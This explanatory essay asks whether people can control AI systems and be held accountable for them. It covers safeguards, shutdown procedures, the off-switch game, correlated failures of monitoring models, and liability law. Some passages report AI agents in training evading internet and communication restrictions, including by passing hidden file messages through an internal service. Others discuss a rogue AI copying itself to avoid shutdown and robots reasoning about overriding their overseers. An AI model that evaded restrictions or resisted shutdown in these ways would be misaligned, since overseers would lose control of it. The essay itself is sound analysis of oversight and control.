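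Tools such as spending limits are attractive mainly because they work equally well on an aligned agent, a misaligned one and one that a criminal has tricked. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful, since someone who asks for a persuasive email may want to sell shoes or steal passwords. They would therefore put the main defences in email filters, web browsers and staff training, which have to stop human fraudsters anyway.

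But most of these tools are software, and a capable agent may find a way around them. Least privilege doesn't help if the agent finds a flaw in the program that enforces it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can use AI to find and fix such flaws first. This is reasonable if the defenders have equally good models and enough time. Defenders can also look inside their own systems, which an attacker usually can't. Narayanan and Kapoor revised some of their views in September 2026, after break-ins by AI agents that summer.

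### Forecasting as a test

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in many areas chance limits how well anyone can do, and that trained people are already close to the limit. They made the testable prediction that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams.

The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) gives the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means the two teams did equally well.

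| Season | Bots' score relative to professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals were still ahead in summer 2026, but by so little that the result is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 93% of the time. When Metaculus ranked people and bots individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before.

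Other comparisons give similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting events. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the professional forecaster de Neufville withdrew his view of a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. At the time, a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. AI systems took the top two places in September, the first time an AI had won, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

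The prediction has barely survived. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a tie if people and bots have both reached the limit that chance imposes. *The copier line* offers some support for this. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 did worse than the market price they could see when they made their forecasts, and none demonstrably beat it. But a tie could also mean that the bots are in the process of overtaking people. They gained about 20 points on people in a year, and only later seasons can show whether they have stopped gaining, because the change between spring and summer 2026 was too small to tell.

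Even a tie matters for control, because software is easy to copy. Ten professionals can study only so many questions in a week, whereas a company can run a thousand copies of a good bot at once. The wider claim, that AI will far surpass people at few tasks, has held up less well. AI now solves important open problems in mathematics, and 日本時事新聞 mentions that OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work together to solve one of the most famous, the Navier–Stokes problem. Finding a security hole in a program takes some of the same patience and reasoning as a proof and, unlike a proof, gives a machine power.

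Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. This matters more for control, since an AI may get around its restrictions by persuading the people who enforce them. They note that researchers have mostly tested persuasion when little was at stake, for example by testing whether a model could get people to give a £20 bonus to charity. Those tests are weak evidence about whether an AI could talk an engineer into giving it a password.

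### Chips, electricity and copies

Some people think humans have a more basic, physical advantage because an AI system, however intelligent, runs on chips in a building and needs electricity that somebody pays for. Alan Turing suggested in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments".

The case is strongest for training. Developers train a leading model on tens of thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that may use as much electricity as a city. Very few companies can make the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, and a new chip factory takes years to build. A government can easily find a data centre of that size and cut off its power. An AI that tried to train a more powerful successor would need people's cooperation at almost every stage.

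Running an existing model takes far less hardware and electricity than training one. A model with a trillion weights, each taking up half a byte, is a 500-gigabyte file that fits on a portable hard drive. A single server with eight high-end chips could run it, using about as much electricity as a few kitchen ovens, which is too little for anyone to find the server from electricity bills. Companies already run several copies of their models in different places, and Vox points out that a rogue AI trying to avoid shutdown would quickly copy itself to any server it could reach. To do this, it would need access to its own weights and to suitable chips, and companies can guard both.

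Developers can't guard or recall model weights they have published. A company that offers its model only over the internet can stop it everywhere by shutting down its servers. Once people have downloaded the weights, stopping the model requires everyone with a copy to agree, and one of them might have removed the model's safety training.

### What a working stop requires

A power switch is only part of what people need to stop an AI system. They have to:

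1. notice that something is wrong;
2. identify the system responsible;
3. decide to stop it;
4. carry out the decision;
5. reach every copy, along with anything the system has left running elsewhere.

If people fail at any of these, the system keeps going.

Identifying the system responsible can be difficult even when the damage is obvious. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that the American research organisation RAND ran four times, in which participants played the president's national security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The responses they wanted for China, terrorists and an AI were incompatible, so they couldn't sensibly act until they knew which was responsible. Many also thought that rogue agents, if responsible, would already have spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible.

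Deciding to switch off an AI system is harder when people depend on it. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Switching off an AI system that millions of businesses rely on could have similar effects, but someone would have to choose to cause them, perhaps because of an alarm that might be false. That person will be tempted to wait for more evidence. Companies can make the choice easier by maintaining and practising another way to do the work, but this costs money and has no visible benefit until they need it.

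Carrying out a decision to intervene is the part that engineers can improve most directly. In November 2026 OpenAI described a system that tracks the models running on its research computers and can stop them. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the halt system breaks down, the models stop too. 日本時事新聞 explains that the halt takes place in the computers that run the model, so it doesn't depend on researchers remembering to add a stop function to each experiment. Most importantly, it doesn't depend on the model complying.

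Thirty-five seconds is quick for a person, but in that time 10,000 agents that each act once every five seconds will take 70,000 more actions before they stop. The halt also doesn't undo anything, so emails the agents have sent stay sent, and programs they have started on other companies' computers keep running.

Shutdown time is also counted only from the decision to shut down. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got round its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. By OpenAI's account, monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the company didn't stop the job for about another two and a half hours. If the reviewers spent most of that time working out what had happened, a faster switch would have saved very little. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when its monitors detect that a model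 in training has reached the internet. That removes the wait for a decision, but only for this kind of problem, and it causes some false alarms.

### If an AI has already spread

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines three desperate measures that people have proposed for the worst case. He assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and is about to cause a catastrophe. He considers only measures that could work worldwide and that the United States could take alone and at short notice.

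One option for stopping an AI is to explode nuclear warheads in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. At its strongest, the pulse would induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal walls reduces the field inside to a tenth, and many data centres are similar. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 warheads. The pulses might wreck the power grid but leave well-shielded machines working, which would hurt people more than the AI. The explosions would also look to other nuclear powers exactly like the start of a nuclear attack.

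Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and to coordinate its copies. Governments could interfere with the systems that direct traffic and look up addresses, or physically disconnect important equipment. However, engineers designed the internet to route around failures, so some of it would probably survive. The shutdown would also cut off the banks, hospitals and emergency services that people would need to respond.

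The last idea is to release another AI to hunt the first. This would do less damage if it worked, but nobody has shown that it would work, and the second AI could also get out of control.

Vermeer concludes that none of these measures is likely to be reliable, and that preventing the situation matters most. He deliberately left out more local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, so his study doesn't show that an early shutdown would fail. His conclusion fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view fairly well, since they want to keep AI from gaining that much power. But it means people have the physical advantage only while they know where the copies are.

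### Whether a machine would accept the switch

An AI system is harder to stop if it resists being shut down. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. It starts from the premise that a machine with almost any goal has some reason to avoid shutdown, even without an instinct for survival. As co-author Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

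In the game, a robot is considering an action. Its goal is to do what is good for a particular person, but it isn't sure what that is. It can switch itself off, act without giving her a chance to intervene, or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the action is worth +10 to her and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Switching off is worth 0. Let *e* be the probability that she makes the wrong choice, whether the action is good or bad.

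| Robot's choice | Average result if the action is good | Average result if it is bad | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a perfect overseer | 10 | 0 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
| Wait for one who errs at rate *e* | 10(1 − *e*) | −20*e* | 8 − 12*e* |

With a perfect overseer, waiting is worth twice as much as acting, because the robot keeps all the good results and the overseer prevents the bad ones. The robot therefore has a reason to protect its off switch, even though it thinks the action is probably good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

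The result depends on her choice giving the robot information about the action. If she tossed a coin, *e* would be one half, and waiting would be worth 2. Waiting and acting without her are worth the same when 8 − 12*e* = 4, so *e* = 1/3. If the robot estimates that she makes the wrong choice more than a third of the time, it does better by acting without her.

A more confident robot tolerates fewer human mistakes. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so waiting is better only if the human errs less than about 2% of the time. This may be desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a car that wrongly estimated that its adult passengers err as often as toddlers would also deny them the switch, because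 it acts on its estimate of *e*, not the true rate.

Real people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a formula that reflects this. In one version, the person would wrongly stop the good action 27% of the time and wrongly allow the bad one 12% of the time. Waiting would then be worth about 5.4, still more than 4. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the opposite problem, a very uncertain robot that asks so often it is hardly worth having. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lets the person send messages to the robot and finds that she has no reason to lie.

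Ryan Carey objected in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that the robot defers only if its programmers have correctly described what people might want. A programming error might, for example, leave out the possibility that the action is harmful, making the robot certain that the action is worth +10. Acting at once is then worth 10, and waiting for someone who errs at rate *e* is worth 10(1 − *e*), which is less if she ever makes mistakes. If she reaches for the switch, the robot can only conclude that she has made a mistake, because it assigns zero probability to the action being harmful.

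This is a serious objection, because people most need an off switch when the programmers have made an error. Carey would prefer shutdown to depend on something smaller, such as one simple module that engineers have checked. Examples include the counter that stops an agent after 1,000 actions and, on a larger scale, a halt system that cuts off a model's output from outside. In the game, the designers also give the robot explicit probabilities for what people want. Nobody builds language models that way, so the proof doesn't show whether today's agents would leave the switch alone.

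### Several safeguards at once

Since every safeguard sometimes fails, engineers use several, an approach known as defence in depth. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes four layers the company relies on: training the model to behave as intended (alignment), restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring the model so that people can step in. OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm, so during training it relies mainly on restriction and monitoring.

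Suppose a company has three safeguards, and each misses one dangerous action in 100. If their failures are independent, all three will miss the same action about once in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). But if one dangerous action in 1,000 has a feature that gets past all three, then all three will miss about one in 1,000, even if their other failures are independent.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it changes which improvements are worth making. Even if the company eliminated every miss that had a different cause, the total would still be one in 1,000. Adding a fourth safeguard that the same feature could fool wouldn't help either. But halving the number of actions with that feature would halve the risk.

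Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment shows how programs can have common causes of failure even when their developers share no work. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the experiment. Most were very reliable, and six didn't fail on any of the million test inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as would be expected if the versions failed independently, and eight failed together on two of the inputs.

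Language models have more in common than those students did, since their developers train them on much of the same text by similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on a question with four options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar mistakes, and so did larger, more accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. When one model marked other models' answers, it gave higher marks to models that resembled it.

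Companies that use one model to check another get less protection when both models tend to fail on the same tasks. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous mistake in one task in 100, and the checker normally misses one mistake in 100. If these failures were independent, a mistake would get through in one task in 10,000. But if the checker misses 30% of this particular agent's mistakes because the two models share weaknesses, a mistake will get through in 30 tasks in 10,000.

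Restrictions on what a model can reach may also share a weakness. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were supposed to have no contact with one another or with the internet. According to 日本時事新聞, they got around both restrictions through a single internal service that supplied software components, leaving files there as messages to each other and using it to reach the internet. After the September case, OpenAI added blocks at two layers that it describes as independent.

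Engineers can make safeguards less likely to fail for the same reason by combining different kinds, such as a second model, a spending limit and an attentive bank clerk who phones to confirm large payments. But a company can't tell how independent its safeguards are by testing each one separately. It has to attack them all together and count how often they all fail. Even then, the 3/T rule limits what a record with no failures can show, however many safeguards there are.

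## The view that law and institutions keep people accountable for AI

When safeguards fail and an AI system causes harm, a court can order a company to pay for it without deciding whether anyone could have stopped the system. Courts already treat employers this way. If a delivery driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, his employer usually has to pay, even though nobody else at the company could have stopped him at that moment. People who hold this view conclude that someone can be held accountable for an AI system whether or not they controlled it in the particular case, and that the law only has to decide who.

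Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argue in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017) that the law should never hold the machine itself accountable. They were responding to the European Parliament, which had asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for any damage they cause.

They accept that a legislature could make an AI system a legal person. A legal person is anything to which a legal system gives rights and duties, and legislatures have already given that status to companies and, in New Zealand, to a river. But they think people would suffer for it. Suppose a haulage firm's lorries are driven by an AI system that is legally a person. After a crash, the victim has to sue the system, which has £500 in the bank, while the firm keeps its profits. A court can't do much else to the system, since prison and public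 disgrace have no effect on it.

Their main precedent is the International Tin Council, through which a group of states tried to manage the world tin market. The council borrowed heavily and couldn't pay its debts when the price of tin collapsed. Creditors sued the member states, but the British courts held that the debts belonged to the council alone. Judges can sometimes make a company's owners pay its debts, but they rarely do, and an autonomous machine may have no owner.

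Requiring an electronic person to carry insurance could protect victims, but a law could just as easily require the owner to buy it, so personhood would add only protection from liability for the owner. The Commission never proposed the new status, and Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. Owners can still limit their liability despite these laws, because anyone can set up a limited company with almost no assets and have it run the AI system.

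### Three kinds of claim

Suppose a landlord tells an AI system that controls the heating in a block of flats to reduce the gas bill. On the coldest night of the year, the system turns off the boiler, and nobody can find the reason in its weights. The pipes burst and flood a tenant's flat. The developer had tested the system on hundreds of simulated winters, and it had never done this before.

| Claim | What the tenant has to show | The developer's best reply |
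|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the flood | "We tested it properly, and nobody could have foreseen this" |
| Product liability | The system was defective, and the defect caused the flood | "It was as safe as anyone could expect" |
| Strict liability for a dangerous activity | The activity caused the flood | "Heating a building isn't that kind of activity" |

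Unexpected behaviour causes the most trouble in negligence claims. *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of an AI liability bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes negligence as conduct that creates "an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm". If a system's behaviour surprised everyone, its developer will say that the harm wasn't foreseeable.

This defence is weaker than it sounds, because courts usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. In the British case of *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and it exploded and burned him badly. The Post Office had to pay because anyone could have foreseen a burn, even though nobody had expected an explosion. Similarly, a developer that lets an AI system control a boiler can foresee that the building might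 freeze, even if it can't foresee why.

The tenant must also show that reasonable care would have prevented the flood. She could point out that a cheap thermostat, separate from the AI, would have turned the heating back on at 5°C. The developer wouldn't gain much by replying that none of its competitors fits one. In Scientific American's *Intelligent to a Fault*, the legal technology executive Nicolas Economou recalls the *T. J. Hooper* case of the 1930s, about two barges lost in a storm. Few such boats carried radios at the time, but the court held that the owner should have fitted them. But if the developer did take every reasonable precaution, the tenant loses and has to pay for the damaged carpets herself.

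Product liability would help her then, because a careful manufacturer is still liable for a defective product. But it is hard to say what counts as a defect in a trained model. A cracked bottle differs from its maker's design, but every copy of a model has the same weights, so the tenant would have to argue that the design is bad. Many American courts would then expect her to show that a safer design was available, which brings back much of the argument about reasonable care. American courts have also often doubted that software is a product, though in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed.

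The landlord may be liable too. Economou suggests that responsibility should depend on control, so the manufacturer of a self-driving car bears more responsibility when the driver has no control over the car. By that reasoning, a landlord who set the system's target and ignored its warnings would bear more responsibility than one who only paid for the system.

### Blaming the machine

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that a passenger could claim the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Another page on the same website ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest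 and fees.

Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The phrase about a separate legal entity is Rivers's summary of the airline's argument, though the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) repeats a press report that attributes it to the airline. The argument would also have excused the airline for what its human staff told customers.

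*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is famous, but it decides less than many people suppose. In an email to other legal scholars titled "Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149", Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Rivers, who decided the case, found that Air Canada had been careless about the chatbot's accuracy, so he didn't have to decide what happens when a company takes proper care and its AI still misleads a customer.

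California has since barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The legislature passed this rule, Civil Code section 1714.46, as AB 316, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The state Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no case in which this defence had succeeded, so the law mostly prevents a future problem.

One such problem comes from comparing AI systems to employees. An employer usually doesn't have to pay for what a driver does on a private trip, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wondered whether owners of rogue AI systems would similarly argue that the systems had gone beyond their duties. The new section probably blocks that argument.

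The final text of AB 316 doesn't impose strict liability, though TechNet, a trade group, had objected that the bill would do so for any harm involving AI. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The developer of the heating system can't tell a Californian court, "The AI chose to turn off the boiler, so it wasn't our doing." But it can still make the stronger argument that no reasonable developer would have foreseen the danger. AB 316 therefore ensures that the defendants are people or companies, without guaranteeing that any of them will have to pay.

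### Europe's rules on defective products

The tenant would have a better chance in the European Union, where *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and expressly counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. All 27 member states must put it into national law by 9 December, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in June that Germany, Finland and several others had only draft bills.

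Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect. Courts have to consider any ability to keep learning after release, and Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024) concludes that manufacturers may be liable if such a product develops harmful behaviour unexpectedly. Everyone's surprise at the boiler's behaviour would then help the tenant, because people are entitled to expect heating that stays on in a frost.

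She would still have to prove the defect and its link to the flood, which is hard when nobody can interpret the model's weights. The directive makes this easier in two ways. If the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence when the court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and the developer then has to disprove it. The developer can't use its terms of service to exclude her claim, and it can't reduce what it owes her by showing that a hacker also contributed.

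The directive has one defence that could matter a great deal for AI. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product. Developers of trained models could claim this about almost any fault in the weights, and if courts agreed, the directive would do little for people harmed by such faults.

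A decision under the old rules suggests that courts may not agree. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), 114 patients in England had caught hepatitis C from transfusions, some of them before any test could identify infected blood. But the producers knew that some bags were infected, and the High Court held that the defence doesn't cover a known risk just because nobody can detect it in a particular item. AI developers also know that their models sometimes misbehave in ways that testing misses. The ruling doesn't bind EU courts, though, and they may distinguish a known virus from a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had thought of. Member states may also abolish the defence for particular categories of product if they can justify this in the public interest.

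The directive leaves out a lot. It exempts free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, or the loss of personal data files. A company therefore can't use the directive if the bill-paying agent sends its money to a forger or if an agent breaks into its servers. It would have to rely on its contracts or on national negligence law. The Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI liability to make such claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, according to Chambers' *The EU’s Approach to AI Liability*.

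### A legal duty to keep systems stoppable

The EU's AI Act requires some control before anything goes wrong. Its rule on human oversight, published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, covers high-risk systems, such as those companies use to choose job applicants. Developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, reject or reverse its output, and halt it with a "stop" button or something similar. The rule doesn't establish how well people can do this in practice.

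The duty isn't in force yet. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

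Even then, it won't cover older systems unless their design changes significantly. A company could start selling a hiring system in November 2027, leave the design unchanged, and never have to add the stop button. The exception is systems intended for use by public authorities, which have to comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

Once the duty applies, it could also help people who sue. Under the product directive, courts presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Someone injured because nobody could stop a high-risk system might then need to prove only that it had no working stop function and that this caused the injury, without having to explain the system's weights.

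### Advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, proposes a simpler rule, which is to hold advanced AI to strict liability. American courts already impose strict liability for ultrahazardous activities, those that remain seriously dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. The standard example is blasting with dynamite. If a blast throws a rock onto someone's roof, the engineers must pay for the damage, however careful they were.

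Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, wrote this in July 2026, shortly after the break-ins by OpenAI's agents. He thinks advanced AI meets the description because its makers themselves say that their models are getting better at breaking into computer systems and that no guardrail is perfect. Under his proposal, the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it could each be liable for the whole of any harm. Judges and juries wouldn't have to work out from the latest research what a careful AI developer does.

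There is an economic argument for strict liability. Suppose that, even after every reasonable precaution, each test of a model that can hack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $50 million of damage to outsiders. Under negligence, a careful developer pays for none of the damage, so it will run a test even if it expects to learn very little. Under strict liability, each test adds an expected $50,000 to the developer's costs, so it has a reason to skip tests that are worth less than that.

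Whether courts would accept the proposal depends on how they identify ultrahazardous activities. Many use six factors from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American law by the American Law Institute. Courts weigh the factors together, and an activity doesn't have to satisfy every one.

| Factor | How advanced AI compares |
|---|---|
| A high risk of harm to people, land or possessions | Uncertain, since most of the harm from break-ins is to data and money |
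| The harm is likely to be great | Possible, though Porcaro describes the data taken in July as fairly benign |
| Reasonable care can't remove the risk | Disputed |
| The activity isn't common | False of chatbots, but true of testing models that can hack |
| The activity is unsuited to its location | Hard to apply to software that can reach computers anywhere |
| The danger outweighs the value to the community | Probably false of most uses |

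The third factor counted against strict liability in a well-known 1990 case, *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid*. A toxic chemical had leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, and the railway wanted the chemical's manufacturer to pay nearly $1 million for the clean-up. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability because, he reasoned, careful maintenance and inspection could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was enough.

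OpenAI could make the same argument about its agents and quote LeCun, who called the incidents "totally preventable". Porcaro himself writes that OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards, which sounds like ordinary negligence. His proposal fits better where some danger remains despite good safeguards. People who think nobody can fully control advanced AI should therefore find strict liability more attractive than LeCun does.

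More than a billion people use AI, and such common use is another obstacle to treating it as ultrahazardous. American courts don't treat driving as ultrahazardous because nearly everybody does it, even though road accidents kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States. Porcaro also concedes that the doctrine has traditionally depended on a risk of physical harm, so courts would have to extend it to cover stolen data.

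A court is therefore unlikely to apply the label to advanced AI in general. It might accept a narrower description, such as using an internet-connected machine to run a model that can break into computers. A state legislature could also write that description into law without waiting for a court, since this area of law belongs mainly to the states.

### When the loss is bigger than the company

Strict liability makes a company pay for all the harm it causes only if the company has enough money. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion loss. The expected cost is $100 million. But if the developer has only $1 billion in assets, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected cost is $10 million. Other people bear the remaining $90 million.

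Now suppose a safeguard costing $30 million would remove the risk completely. It is well worth buying for society, which would save $100 million. But the company would spend $30 million to save $10 million, so it has a financial reason not to buy it. A larger potential disaster wouldn't change the company's calculation, because it goes bankrupt at $1 billion whether the loss is $10 billion or $100 billion.

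The largest AI companies could pay $10 billion, so the example better fits small developers and people who download published weights. But a big enough loss would be more than anyone could pay. A large company may also put its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets.

A company in this position won't choose to insure against the whole loss, because an insurer would have to charge at least $100 million and the company's own share of the risk is worth only $10 million. If the law made full cover compulsory, the company would have to either pay that premium or install the $30 million safeguard and ask for a lower one. A company that couldn't afford either would have to give up the project, which would be the right result if the project was worth less than the harm it risked.

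This depends on whether the insurer can tell how risky the system is. By the 3/T rule, a hundred company-years without a catastrophe are consistent with a risk of up to 3% a year, and the fair premium for a 3% risk would be $300 million. Insurers also prefer risks that affect one customer at a time, as house fires usually do, but a fault in a popular model could affect all its users on the same day. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike failure of 2024 cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, and that their policies would cover only 10% to 20% of it. In 2025 several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

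Nuclear power shows that compulsory insurance can work for rare disasters, within limits. Since 1957, the Price-Anderson Act has required operators of American reactors to show that they can pay for an accident. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, all the operators must contribute to a common fund. Together, the insurance and the fund provide about $16 billion. The law also caps the industry's liability at that amount, so the public still carries part of the risk of the very worst accidents. The EU's product directive doesn't require insurance, but it allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of bankrupt companies.

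Another possible remedy is punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish or deter. They achieve nothing after a catastrophe, because the company has already lost everything. Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) therefore suggests that courts should impose them after smaller accidents that reveal a risk of a much larger one.

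Suppose the same company also has a 10% chance each year of a minor accident that does $50 million of damage and could easily have been much worse. If a court added $900 million in punitive damages after such an accident, the expected cost of those damages would be 10% of $900 million, or $90 million a year, which equals the part of the risk that the company was leaving to other people. The company could also just about afford to pay.

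American law would have to change before courts could regularly award punitive damages this large. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages will seldom be constitutional if they are at least ten times the compensation, and here they would be 18 times the compensation. Many states also allow them only for malicious or reckless conduct, so a developer that had been merely unlucky or a little careless would not owe them. Most European countries rarely award them.

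### Harm that money can't repair

Compensation comes after the harm. It can replace the tenant's carpets, and perhaps a company's lost income, but it can't bring back someone who has died or make stolen medical records secret again. Courts still award money in these cases because they have nothing better to offer, and because the prospect of paying makes other companies more careful.

The prospect of liability has the least effect where the danger is greatest. A developer that believes its system will probably make it rich, with a small chance of a disaster that would ruin it anyway, has little to fear from a lawsuit. Liability also doesn't influence a criminal who expects to stay anonymous. If an AI system caused a catastrophe on the scale Yampolskiy fears, the courts might not survive to hear the case.

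Institutions can also act before anyone is hurt. A regulator can investigate a company without waiting for a lawsuit, as the US Federal Trade Commission is doing with OpenAI and Anthropic, and it can refuse permission to operate. The United States relies on licensing as well as insurance to make nuclear power safe. Before starting a reactor, an operator needs a licence, which requires satisfying the regulator that it can run the reactor safely and shut it down.

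## Whether people can be accountable for what they could not predict or prevent

A court can order a company to pay for a flood even if nobody at the company deserves blame for it. For moral blame, most philosophers accept some version of the control condition, which says that a person is to blame for an outcome only if she could foresee and influence it. For example, a bus driver who has a heart attack at the wheel, with no earlier symptoms, isn't to blame for the crash.

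The condition excuses fewer people than it seems to, because it doesn't require control at the moment of the harm. A driver who falls asleep on the motorway is still accountable if he chose to set off after a night without rest. Aristotle mentioned lawmakers who doubled the penalties for drunken offenders because the offenders could have stayed sober. Ignorance isn't always an excuse either. A landlord who never had the boiler inspected can't defend himself by saying he didn't know it was faulty. Much of the dispute about AI is over how far back this reasoning can go.

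### Matthias's argument

Most later writers on the subject are answering Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. His argument is about machines that learn, and he applies it to moral and legal responsibility alike:

1. People are justly responsible for something only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives.
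2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually has this control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so she answers for the results of using it. If it does something else, the manufacturer answers.
3. The makers of a learning machine can't predict what it will do, because its behaviour comes partly from its surroundings.
4. The operator often can't step in, because the machine has more information than she does or acts too fast.
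5. So for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be justly responsible.
6. Society won't give up these machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

Matthias illustrates the second premise with a candle. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle in the ordinary way is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

His example for the third is a group of 16 lifts in a 90-floor tower. Their control software keeps learning by trial and error. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, for instance, it learns to send idle lifts there to wait. Learning this way makes some errors unavoidable. One day an executive on the 34th floor waits half an hour for a lift and misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but it couldn't have predicted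 this wait.

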